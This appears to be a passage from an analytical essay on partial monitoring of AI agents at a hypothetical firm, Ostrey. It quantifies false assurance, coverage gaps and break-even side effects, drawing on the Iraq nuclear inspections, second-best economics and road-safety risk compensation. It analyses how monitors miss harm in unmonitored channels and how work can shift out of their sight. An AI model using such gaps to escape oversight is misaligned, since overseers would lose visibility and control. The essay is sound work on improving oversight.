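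Further months without alerts justify little additional confidence. Suppose a problem persists from month to month, and each month the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching it if it is in a monitored channel. After a year without alerts, the correct estimate of the chance that a problem exists is 13.0%, and it will never go lower, because the monitor cannot find a problem in a channel it does not cover. A reader who assumes full coverage would estimate 0.2% after only three months. The gap between justified and actual confidence therefore widens as the quiet period continues.

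Experience may not correct the mistake either. Schneier (2008) argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people's sense of security tends to match reality when they have enough good and bad examples to learn from and emotion does not distort their judgment. People can judge a new burglar alarm by watching crime rates, but they cannot judge a new antiterrorism system by counting attacks if there were none before or after it. Ostrey's directors would learn quickly about small, frequent errors in customer chat, but they might wait years for a serious problem among the staff-installed agents to reveal their mistake.

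The calculation also assumes that the monitor is working. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) agree that surprise-free operation "rightly reassures us", but they also consider what follows if the argument for a system's safety is wrong. They imagine an aircraft whose chance of an accident is at most one in a million per flight if the argument is correct. If people are only 90% confident in the argument, and the risk could be anything if the argument is wrong, the upper limit on the risk is about 10% per flight.

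A monitor also produces no alerts when someone has switched it off, as happened for eleven months with Anthropic's misuse filters on its human-feedback platforms. If there is a 10% chance that Ostrey's monitor is not working, the correct estimate after a quiet month rises only from 14.5% to 15.1%, because the monitor was missing most problems anyway. The same doubt would raise the estimate from 4.8% to 6.5% for a firm that monitored every channel. Doubts about whether a monitor works matter most when people expect it to catch nearly everything.

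### Nuclear inspections in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, faced a similar gap in Iraq before 1991. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the agency's inspections. The IAEA's standard text for safeguards agreements, INFCIRC/153, covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but in practice inspectors mainly checked the material a government had declared, at the sites it had declared. In Iraq, they worked mainly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they compared the nuclear fuel with the official records. As late as November 1990, they found the declared material in place.

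After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave the IAEA much wider access. Its inspectors discovered a large secret programme that included several methods of enriching uranium, the step that can make it usable in a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. The IAEA told the Security Council in a 1997 report that it had found no indication that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by its own methods.

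The earlier inspections were accurate about what they covered. Coverage of the declared sites was high, but that measure left out the undeclared work, just as Ostrey's inventory leaves out agents that nobody has listed. The inspections still had some value, because the declared fuel included highly enriched uranium. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract that uranium for a weapon.

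It is harder to say how much false assurance the inspections created. Some governments were plainly not reassured. In 1981, for example, Israel had bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha even though it was under IAEA safeguards. It is also impossible to observe how governments would have treated Iraq without inspections. The case shows that a true report about declared sites can coexist with a large undeclared programme, but not that the report made other countries less careful.

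The IAEA changed its rules in response. In 1992 its board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections, including at undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). A country that accepts the protocol must declare more of its nuclear-related work and give inspectors access to more places, where they can take samples to look for traces of undeclared activity.

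The IAEA's annual safeguards statements now reflect the difference. For a country with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force, the agency concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It can extend the conclusion to *all* nuclear material once the protocol is in force and the agency's evaluation has found no sign of undeclared activity.

### Whether informed managers are misled

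Partial monitoring does not have to mislead anyone, because a competent manager may know what the monitors cover. Ostrey's head of IT chose the two monitored channels and is unlikely to mistake them for all four. Someone who also knows how the harm is distributed can work out the 14.5% and has no false assurance.

However, knowing that a gap exists is easier than knowing how much harm it contains. Suppose the head of IT believes that the unmonitored channels account for 40% of expected harm, when the true figure is 60%. The estimate after a quiet month is then 11.5% instead of 14.5%. The head of IT could not discover the error from the monitor's records, because they contain no information about those channels.

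The people who make decisions may also know less than the people who run the monitor. The head of IT might tell the head of operations that there were no alerts in customer chat or the coding tool, and the head of operations might tell the board that there were no alerts. Both statements are true, but the board doesn't know which channels were monitored. The case of Iraq suggests that public knowledge of a limit may not be enough to prevent false assurance, since the IAEA's dependence on declarations was no secret.

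Being frank about a monitor's limits may not weaken support for it, though managers might worry that it will. Sandman describes evidence from informal focus groups with hotel staff in Malaysia. Some heard enthusiastic messages about hand-washing as protection against bird flu, and others heard that it was "not all that great" but the best protection available. Those who heard the more modest message planned to wash their hands more. The groups were small and reported only their intentions, so Sandman does not treat the result as proof.

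### Evidence on confidence and coverage

There is little evidence on how often partial monitoring creates false assurance. Researchers would need to measure confidence and harm-weighted coverage in the same organisations, and compare the results with organisations that had no monitoring or with measurements from before it began. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey of confidence and unknown agents comes closest, but it lacks that comparison and did not measure the share of harm that respondents' monitors covered.

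Research on other safety activities has similar gaps. Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* describes a survey in which most respondents thought audits offered more than a site could achieve by assessing itself with some support, partly because audits uncover major risks the site did not know about. About 30% agreed that a major accident after an audit would mean the audit had failed. The survey recorded beliefs about audits and did not check them against what audits find. Bateman, on the forum of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, summarises research by Ben Hutchinson as finding that safety audits were poor at detecting early signs of disaster and worked more as a source of comfort. That is closer to a direct test, but a monitor that records agents' actions continuously may behave differently from a workplace audit.

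There is little good evidence about the results even of safety cases, which several industries have used for decades. *Ethical Assurance* reports that it is difficult to collect statistically meaningful data on their effects. According to Provan and Rae, much of the existing evidence comes either from people invested in the method, who describe successful uses, or from sceptics, who point to accidents that happened despite a safety case. These examples can't establish how often a safety activity leaves people overconfident. It is also unknown how often false assurance occurs among firms that monitor AI agents, although it is easy to see how months without a reported problem could produce it.

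### When a mistaken belief does harm

False assurance causes harm only when it changes a decision. A study that Sandman cites gives a possible example. Among healthcare workers who had a flu-like illness, 45% of those vaccinated against flu went to work, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. The study suggested that vaccination might have made people think they were less likely to have flu or pass it on. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as sick pay, so the study cannot establish that false assurance was the cause.

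At Ostrey, overconfident directors might give agents more access, or reviewers might check less of the agents' work. In the simplest case, the firm fails to carry out a search. Suppose an audit of all four channels would cost £10,000 and be certain to find any serious problem in time to prevent a £100,000 loss. The audit is worth buying if the chance of a problem is above 10%. With no monitor, the directors would put that chance at 20% and order the audit. After a quiet month, directors who interpret the evidence correctly would lower their estimate to 14.5% and still order it, but those who rely on activity coverage would lower theirs to 8.3% and cancel it. Their mistake has an expected cost of £4,500, because the audit would have prevented an expected loss of £14,500 for £10,000.

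At some other audit prices, the same mistaken belief would cost nothing because it would not change the directors' decision. At £17,000, directors who read the evidence correctly would also cancel the audit, and rightly. At £3,000, even directors who assumed full coverage would order it, because they would still put the chance of a problem at 4.8%.

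## The argument that partial monitoring can be worse than none

Ostrey's cancelled audit is a small example of partial monitoring being worse than none. Without a monitor, the directors would buy the £10,000 audit every month and lose nothing to undetected problems. With a monitor, directors who read quiet months correctly would skip the audit only when the monitor had caught the problem, so their average monthly cost would fall to £9,360. With the same monitor, directors who rely on activity coverage would never buy the audit. In 136 months out of 1,000, a problem would go undetected and cost £100,000, for an average of £13,600 a month.

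### Four premises

The general argument has four premises:

1. Monitoring covers only part of the harm that agents could do.
2. People believe that it covers more than it does.
3. This belief, or the monitoring itself, changes what people or agents do.
4. The change adds more harm than the monitoring prevents.

If all four claims hold, the organisation is less safe than it would be with no monitoring. Surveys leave little doubt that coverage is usually incomplete, and overconfidence is a plausible result. The argument depends mostly on the claim about size. A change in behaviour that adds 10 units of harm at Ostrey still leaves the firm 22 units better off, so evidence that people relax when a monitor is running does not show that the monitor does net harm.

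The argument can hold even if no one is mistaken about what the monitor covers. An employee may move work to an unmonitored agent because they know which channels are monitored.

Partial vaccination against rubella can do harm even when it misleads no one. The disease is usually mild in children, but infection in early pregnancy can cause serious birth defects. Without vaccination, most women catch rubella as children and are immune before they become pregnant. Vaccinating some children slows the spread, so the others tend to catch it later, when some of them are pregnant. *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee* (2024) describes models in which low coverage produces more birth defects than no vaccination. This may have happened in Greece and Costa Rica, which had low routine coverage and no vaccination campaign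 across a wide range of ages. Higher coverage then prevented further cases in both countries.

The share of children who need to be vaccinated depends on how readily the disease spreads, though the traditional advice is about 80%. *Implications of spatially heterogeneous vaccination coverage for the risk of congenital rubella syndrome in South Africa* simulated a programme with lower coverage and found that it would still cut the burden of birth defects to about a third over 30 years, probably because birth and transmission rates were fairly low. Researchers who understand how a measure can backfire still need local figures to predict whether it will.

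### How large a side effect must be

The break-even point is where a side effect of monitoring adds as much harm as the monitoring prevents. Ostrey's agents do 100 units of harm without monitoring and 68 with it. Those 68 are made up of 8 in monitored channels, where the monitor misses a fifth of the original 40, and 60 in unmonitored channels. To break even, the side effect has to add 32 units.

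The simplest side effect is a rise in exposure, the harm that agents would do if the monitor caught nothing. Exposure rises when a firm gives its agents more work, riskier work or wider access. If it rises by the same proportion in every channel, the monitor's benefit disappears after a rise of 47%, which brings the remaining harm from 68 units back to 100. If it rises only in the unmonitored channels, it must rise by 53% there, from 60 units to 92. If it rises only in the monitored channels, it must rise by 400% there to bring the harm the monitor misses from 8 units to 40, because the monitor also stops most of the additional harm.

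Changes in behaviour therefore do far more damage outside the protected group than inside it. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* found a similar pattern in a model of a circumcision programme to reduce HIV infection. The programme prevents 11,200 infections over 20 years if behaviour stays the same. If only the newly circumcised men use condoms less, each fall of 10 percentage points removes about a tenth of the benefit. But many other men in the country already have traditional foreskin cuts and gain no new protection from the programme. If a 10% fall in condom use spreads to them too, the model produces 4,120 more infections than without the programme.

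Work may also move from monitored to unmonitored channels. Suppose half the work in each of Ostrey's monitored channels moves. The half that stays would do 20 units of harm without the monitor, and 4 of these get past it. Existing work in the unmonitored channels still does 60 units, so the moved work can do 36 units before the total reaches 100, the amount of harm with no monitoring. The moved work would have done 20 units in its old channels with no monitor, so the benefit disappears if each moved action becomes more than 36 ÷ 20 = 1.8 times as harmful. If only a tenth of the work moves, each action must become 8.2 times as harmful.

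An average action in Ostrey's unmonitored channels is six times as harmful as one in its monitored channels. If work became six times as harmful when it moved from monitored to unmonitored channels, moving 14% of it would be enough to cancel the benefit of monitoring. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because part of the difference in harm comes from the tasks themselves. A question about baggage allowances doesn't become dangerous when a different agent answers it, but a coding task may if the new agent can access every system its user can.

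Finally, a firm may drop an older safeguard because it now has a monitor. Suppose Ostrey reviews every quarter which accounts can reach which systems, then stops doing so for the unmonitored channels. Harm in those channels was 60 units with the review in place. If it rises to 92 without the review, the increase cancels the benefit of monitoring. That would happen if the review had been stopping 32 of every 92 units, or about 35%.

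Dropping the review in a monitored channel is less serious, since the monitor can take its place. *When are declines in condom use while using PrEP a concern?* applies the same reasoning in a model of sex workers in South Africa who start taking PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. In the model's simplest case, women can stop using condoms without raising their risk if PrEP protects them at least as well as condoms had. That earlier protection depended partly on how often they used condoms, so women who rarely used them have less to lose. At Ostrey, the monitor stops 80% of harm in its own channels, so dropping a safeguard there would raise harm above its original level only if the safeguard had been stopping more than 80%. If the firm dropped the safeguard in every channel, the threshold would be 32%, the share of all harm that the monitor stops.

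Firms may lose such safeguards gradually. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes "practical drift", in which operators loosen one control after another to improve performance. For example, an airport might shorten the time each aircraft spends on the runway in good weather. If no accident follows, people stop seeing the looser practice as a violation, and the accident-free record hides the growing risk. A monitor that produces few alerts could make this drift easier. *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe* (2016) warned of the problem in software, where managers might put too much faith in automated safety checks and give up the full safety analysis.

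The general formulas use *c* for harm-weighted coverage, *d* for the detection rate and *s* for the share of monitored work that moves:

| Side effect | Break-even point at Ostrey | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises in every channel | 47% rise | cd ÷ (1 − cd) |
| Exposure rises in unmonitored channels only | 53% rise | cd ÷ (1 − c) |
| Exposure rises in monitored channels only | 400% rise | d ÷ (1 − d) |
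| Half the monitored work moves | Each action 1.8 times as harmful | 1 + d(1 − s) ÷ s |
| An older safeguard lapses in unmonitored channels | It had been stopping 35% of harm there | cd ÷ (1 − c + cd) |

Reviewers may also pay less attention to the monitor's alerts, which lowers the detection rate. If the rate fell from 80% to 40%, total harm would rise from 68 to 84. At a rate of zero, harm would be 100, the same as without the monitor. Inattention to alerts can therefore eliminate the monitor's benefit, but it cannot by itself make the firm less safe than before. That would happen only if people also gave up checks they made before the firm had the monitor.

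### Low coverage and mistaken beliefs

Low coverage is the easiest to cancel. With a detection rate of 80%, the figures are:

| Harm-weighted coverage | Harm left after monitoring | Break-even rise in every channel | Break-even rise in unmonitored channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 9% | 9% |
| 20% | 84 | 19% | 20% |
| 40% | 68 | 47% | 53% |
| 60% | 52 | 92% | 120% |
| 80% | 36 | 178% | 320% |

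Doubling coverage from 40% to 80% nearly quadruples the rise in exposure needed to cancel the benefit. At Ostrey, a rise of just under half would cancel it, but a manager who uses activity coverage would read the bottom row and think that exposure could almost triple before that happened.

But a low break-even point doesn't make backfiring likely. A monitor that covers 10% of the harm may be so obviously limited that nobody changes their behaviour because of it. The risk is greater when a monitor covers most of the visible activity but little of the harm, since people may respond to the protection they think they have.

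Suppose Ostrey's staff treat any gain in safety as room to take more risk, and stop only when they think harm is back to 100 units. If they know that monitoring leaves 68 units of harm, they will raise exposure by 47% and harm will return to 100. If they believe that it leaves only 36, they will raise exposure by 178% and harm will reach 189. Few people would offset a safety gain so completely, but about a quarter of that 178% increase would cancel the benefit of monitoring. With accurate beliefs, staff would push harm above 100 only if they knowingly accepted more risk than before, perhaps because they wanted the extra work that agents could do.

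### Small effects in combination

Several modest side effects can together make partial monitoring worse than none, even when no single one would. If Ostrey widened its agents' access and this raised exposure by 20% in every channel, that change alone would raise harm from 68 to 81.6. If instead a tenth of the monitored work moved to channels where each action was three times as harmful, harm would rise to 79.2. If instead Ostrey lost a safeguard that had stopped 10% of the harm from existing work in the unmonitored channels, harm would rise to 74.7.

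These three increases add up to 31.5 units, slightly less than the 32 that monitoring removes. But wider access also increases the harm from the work that moved and the work that lost its safeguard, so total harm is 103 when all three happen at once.

Adding guards at nuclear sites raises a similar problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards, but Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the danger. A larger force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers, each guard may leave the work to others, and people who feel well protected may take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three effects and found that infiltration could make additional guards counterproductive, and that it was more damaging when guards left the work to others. Overconfidence left security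 so fragile that infiltration could easily make the system backfire, though overconfidence alone did not.

The outcome of such models can depend on a single assumption. In Sagan's example, one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points because people rely on one another. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that each additional guard more plausibly lowers the others' chance by 15% of its current value. With five guards, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56% in Sagan's version and 92% in Bunn's. A sixth guard reduces Sagan's figure to zero but hardly changes Bunn's.

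Bunn also points out that side effects can be helpful. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from terrorists who outgunned them, so a larger force might make each guard more willing to fight. Similarly, Ostrey might discover a dangerous permission in the coding tool and remove it from the office assistant too. Bunn thinks the possibility that a precaution will backfire is a reason to decide carefully, but doesn't prove that the precaution has no substantial benefit. He recommends measuring the effects in mock attacks, because theory alone can't show how strong they are.

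*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) presents a formal model of a firm that can warn others about a hazard, and the outcome also depends on a threshold. The warning helps people reduce the risk of an accident, but it may prompt a competitor to pursue the same technology, which raises the risk. Suppose the precautions lower the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points and the competitor's pursuit would raise it by 10. The warning makes an accident more likely only if the chance of prompting that pursuit is above 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

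### What "no monitoring" means

The calculations so far assume that Ostrey would run the same agents without monitoring. But its board may have approved customer chat and the coding tool only because the firm could monitor them. If so, neither channel would exist without a monitor, and the remaining agents would do 60 units of harm. With a monitor, the total is 68, so monitoring raises harm by 8 units even if nobody becomes careless and no work moves. If the board had made monitoring a condition of approval only for the coding tool, harm without monitoring would be 70 units, and monitoring would lower it by 2.

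Without the agents, though, employees would have to answer customers and write software themselves. They would also make mistakes, and if those mistakes caused more than 8 units of harm, the monitored agents would be safer. Developers without an official coding tool might also install their own agents. If those agents caused as much harm per action as staff-installed agents do on average, moving just under 4% of the coding work to them would add 8 units of harm.

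The right comparison depends on the decision. A security team deciding whether to monitor agents that will run anyway should compare the harm those agents would do with and without the monitor. A board that will approve agents only if they are monitored should compare monitored agents with whatever would replace them. *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe* makes such a comparison. It warns about excessive faith in automated checks but adds that releasing safety-critical software without building any safety testing into the process would be riskier still.

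Total harm may also be the wrong measure if monitoring leads a firm to use its agents more. Suppose Ostrey gives its agents 47% more work of the same kinds. Total harm returns to 100 units, but harm per task is still 32% lower than without monitoring, and the firm gets much more done. The directors might reasonably accept this. If exposure instead rises by 47% because the agents have wider access while doing the same work, harm per task returns to its original level and the firm gets no extra work in return.

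*Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation after HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* models PrEP among American men who have sex with men, some of whom take more sexual risks once they have the drug. Its "base level" is the infection rate with PrEP and no change in behaviour, at which the drug averts a third of infections over ten years. When the men who often miss doses take more risks too, infections rise above the base level once this response passes a threshold of 60%. PrEP is still far better than no PrEP at that threshold, though a reader who didn't check the baseline could mistake it for the point where the drug starts to do more harm than good.

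### The theory of the second best

Even if monitoring every channel would be safer than monitoring none, monitoring only some of them may not be. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described the general problem in their 1956 paper "The General Theory of Second Best". If a system has several faults and at least one of them can't be fixed, fixing one of the others may make the system worse, even though fixing all of them would make it better. Economists had noticed particular cases since the early nineteenth century, according to Gradoz's *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (2025), but Lipsey and Lancaster provided a general framework.

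Lawson (2022), in *The Epistemology of Second Best*, imagines a smooth pond disturbed by four jackhammers. Removing all four would make the water smooth again, but removing only one might make it rougher, because its waves may have been cancelling some of the waves from the others.

The mathematics, which Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out in detail, concerns the best choice of several quantities x₁ to xₙ. A function F measures how good the outcome is, and a second function G represents the limit on resources. Write Fᵢ for the gain from slightly more of xᵢ, and Gᵢ for what that increase costs in resources. At the best outcome, every quantity satisfies

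Fᵢ ÷ Fₙ = Gᵢ ÷ Gₙ.

In other words, gains are in proportion to costs. Now suppose that something prevents this for x₁, so that F₁ ÷ Fₙ equals k × G₁ ÷ Gₙ, where k is not 1. The best remaining choice of the other quantities has to satisfy

Fᵢ ÷ Fₙ = qᵢ × Gᵢ ÷ Gₙ,

where qᵢ depends on how changes in xᵢ and xₙ affect the condition that no longer holds. Only in special cases is qᵢ equal to 1. Otherwise, keeping the original rule for xᵢ is a mistake, even though it is still possible.

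Lipsey's *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) gives a numerical example with three goods that consumers value equally. The first has a 10% tax that the government cannot remove, the second has a tax that it can change, and the third has no tax. Although the ideal is no tax on any of the goods, removing the second tax in this example makes people worse off if that tax is 9.6% or less. Without it, consumers buy too little of the first good and too much of the other two. A tax of about 4.6% on the second good is best, because it narrows the gap between the two goods' tax rates without discouraging purchases of the second too much.

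Ostrey's channels can interact as well. Staff can move work between them, the same reviewers may cover several, and a permission granted for one may give access to another. Without these connections, monitoring customer chat and the coding tool would leave the other channels at 60 units, and harm would certainly fall to 68. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, agrees that the problem cannot arise between parts of an economy that do not affect each other, though he knows of few proven examples of such separation.

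The theory offers an analogy for monitoring rather than a proof. Wiens warns that political theorists often wrongly assume that any obstacle to an ideal triggers the theorem. Resource limits, for example, are already part of the function G, so lacking the resources to monitor every channel does not by itself produce the result. The original theorem also makes a stronger claim than the analogy needs, as Goodin (2012) explains in *The Bioethics of Second Best*. Lipsey and Lancaster concluded that if one condition for the ideal fails, the best remaining outcome requires departing from all the others. Goodin's more general version holds only that the best remaining outcome need not resemble the ideal in any respect. Neither version specifies how likely a partial measure is to backfire or how much harm it would do.

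Lawson extends the theory to knowledge, and argues that people can make worse decisions with more information if the information is incomplete. This can happen in a particular case, since a true but unrepresentative fact can mislead anyone. But people who interpret free information correctly should not expect to do worse with it on average, because they could always ignore it. Ostrey's directors save £640 a month when they interpret a lack of alerts from the monitor correctly, and lose £3,600 a month when they overestimate its coverage.

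Economists have also disagreed about what to do when nobody knows how the faults interact. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers should then follow the ideal rule wherever they can, which for Ostrey would mean monitoring every channel it can. He assumed that the damage grows faster the further a policy moves from its best setting. If policymakers start at the ideal rule and don't know in which direction the best setting lies, a step the wrong way would do more harm than a step the right way would do good, so they should stay there. Lipsey replied in 2012 that the same logic applies to any other starting point. It is therefore equally a reason for a firm with no monitoring to leave things as they are.

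Lipsey does not accept that conclusion either, because he rejects Ng's assumption about damage. No tax on peanuts, however high, can reduce a whole country's welfare to zero, so at some point further increases must do less additional damage. Without Ng's assumption, there is no general case for following the ideal rule or for keeping things as they are. In his 2007 article, Lipsey argues that advisers can still find improvements case by case, especially when the goal is narrow and they can measure the results. For example, a government might want to cut emissions by a set amount at the lowest cost. Ostrey could apply this to fraudulent refunds by measuring losses across all four channels before and after it starts monitoring one of them, so that the total would still include any fraud that moved to another channel.

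## Risk compensation: whether people take more risk when they feel protected

Monitoring would leave Ostrey no safer if managers and staff responded to it by raising exposure 47% in every channel. Nobody seems to have measured how people respond to monitoring of AI agents. Researchers have studied similar responses to road safety measures for more than fifty years, because governments keep introducing new measures and officials count road deaths.

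### Using up safety and restoring a fixed risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. In a 2000 injury prevention lecture reviewing the subject, James Hedlund describes it as the idea that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely.

Taking more risk when protected can be sensible. The economist Sam Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that safety rules reduce the harm from an accident and so lead drivers to take more risks. His theory does not predict how much more. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, points out that drivers who offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk will probably still be safer than they were before. Monitoring similarly reduces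 the expected harm from giving an AI agent wider access, so a manager may reasonably allow somewhat more access.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis, that people have a target level of risk and become more or less careful until the risk they perceive matches it. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. A slow heater makes the temperature of a house fluctuate, but only a new setting changes the average. Under this theory, if a new cigarette were half as deadly, smokers would smoke twice as many. Ostrey's staff would fit the theory if they raised exposure until they thought harm was back to 100 units.

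Popular accounts often equate risk compensation with Wilde's theory that people keep risk at a constant level. For example, *Psychology Today on Risk Assessment* (Schneier, 2008) quotes a magazine article that defines risk compensation this way.

Supporters of Wilde's theory often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their earlier level within about a year as drivers got used to the change. This is good evidence that people take more care when they feel endangered. But the switch gave drivers no lasting protection, so it cannot show that they would fully offset a real safety gain by taking more risk.

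The theory is also hard to test, because nobody has an independent way to measure a population's target level of risk. If a safety measure permanently reduces accidents, a supporter can conclude that the target fell. Wilde applied the theory to accidents per person or per hour on the road, not per mile, so a fall in accidents per mile is consistent with it if people drive further.

### Peltzman's study and its critics

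In the 1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windscreen that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1972 and a statistical model that included income, alcohol, speed, young drivers and the cost of accidents. He used the years before the rules to project how many people would have died without the rules, then compared the projection with actual deaths.

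The rules appeared to have no effect on the overall death rate. Deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and accidents causing property damage had become more common, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks. Bunk's *The Insidious Idea About “Safety” That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* says Peltzman found that total deaths rose, whereas Vrolix and Econlib report only that they did not fall.

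If the model behind a projection like this leaves out something else that changed on the roads at the same time, the projection attributes the effect of that change to the rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several other researchers had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and accounted for more factors, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

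*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 individual vehicles from 1975 to 1978 instead of national trends. Federal standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and about 37,000 fewer deaths overall. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's explanation predicts.

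### Seat belts

Seat-belt laws provide a clearer test, because belts protect only people inside cars. If belted drivers take more risks, deaths among people outside cars should rise.

Some early studies found this pattern. According to Vrolix, Harvey and Durbin examined Britain's 1983 seat-belt law and found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They cautioned that other factors might have contributed. Evans and Graham studied American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that seat-belt laws reduced occupant deaths by about 8%. In states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence, the laws were associated with 3.4% more deaths among motorcyclists, 8.7% more among pedestrians and 14.3% more among cyclists.

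Even these results imply that added deaths outside cars would offset only part of the lives saved inside them. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), report that about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 people outside cars died on American roads each year. An 8% fall in occupant deaths saves 2,800 lives a year. If deaths outside cars rose by 14.3%, the highest of the American estimates, about 700 more people would die each year, a quarter of the number saved.

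Cohen and Einav found no clear evidence that riskier driving offset the benefit of seat belts. They used data on belt use and deaths from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of belt use and deaths can make belts appear to cause deaths. To avoid this, Cohen and Einav looked at changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. Higher use reduced deaths among occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people. When they repeated the simple comparison, they did find apparent compensation.

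They also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. One possible explanation for the gap is that belted drivers had become more reckless. Another is that people who wear belts only because a law requires it may differ from those who already wore them.

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. The main estimates again showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars, although a few alternative calculations found an increase. In one analysis, the fall in occupant deaths grew from 4.5% in the law's first year to 8.1% after four or more years, whereas Wilde's theory predicts that such gains fade. But these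 figures are deaths per mile, so people may still have offset some of the safety gain by driving further.

### The Munich taxi experiment

There is better evidence of strong compensation with anti-lock brakes (ABS), which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. Random assignment matters because drivers who choose cars with ABS may already be more cautious. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

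Taxis with anti-lock brakes (ABS) had slightly more accidents than taxis without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers, Aschenbrenner and Biehl, examined another year of accidents and again found no overall difference in frequency or severity, though the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads. Vrolix reports that drivers of the ABS taxis went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. The study identified six ways drivers offset the benefit of ABS, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do.

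Other studies found that ABS had little overall benefit. In Oslo, taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without it. In Australia, cars with ABS had fewer collisions of several kinds with other vehicles but left the road more often, and overall crash risk did not change. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, cites studies in which extra single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the advantage of ABS.

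Riskier driving may not explain all of this. In one American study, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to hit the vehicle ahead on wet roads but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because the vehicles behind them could not stop as quickly. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with ABS, and suggested that differences in physical strength might be one reason.

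A small benefit also takes less compensation to cancel than a large one. One forecast was that fitting ABS to every car in Germany would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. If that was correct, drivers could cancel the whole gain by becoming only 11% to 18% more dangerous.

### Experiments on roofs and in go-karts

Experiments that observe behaviour directly often find some risk compensation. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) had participants work on a virtual roof with different amounts of protection. Adding guardrails and a system to catch falling workers led participants to step closer to the edge, lean over it and spend more time at risk. Their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%.

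In one experiment, people who drove a go-kart without a seat belt and then put one on drove significantly faster. A Dutch researcher, Janssen, found similar behaviour on a motorway among drivers who did not normally wear belts. In ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, one of the go-kart researchers argues that risk compensation is real but does not cancel the benefits of protection. For example, American football players take more risks in protective equipment but suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it.

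### How these effects compare with 47%

Seat belts do not protect people outside cars, so deaths among those people are the closest road-safety equivalent to exposure at Ostrey. If those deaths rise by 10% after a seat-belt law, driving has become roughly 10% more dangerous to others. The table shows what would happen if monitoring raised exposure at Ostrey by the same proportions.

| Finding | Increase in danger or risk-taking | Harm at Ostrey after the same rise in exposure |
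|---|---|---|
| Seat belts in the US, Cohen and Einav | None detected | 68 |
| Pedestrian deaths in Britain, Harvey and Durbin | 7.8% | 73 |
| Cyclist deaths in Britain, Harvey and Durbin | 13.4% | 77 |
| Cyclist deaths in some US states, Evans and Graham | 14.3% | 78 |
| *Ostrey's break-even point* | *47%* | *100* |
| Largest increase on a virtual roof, Garza and colleagues | 55% | 105 |

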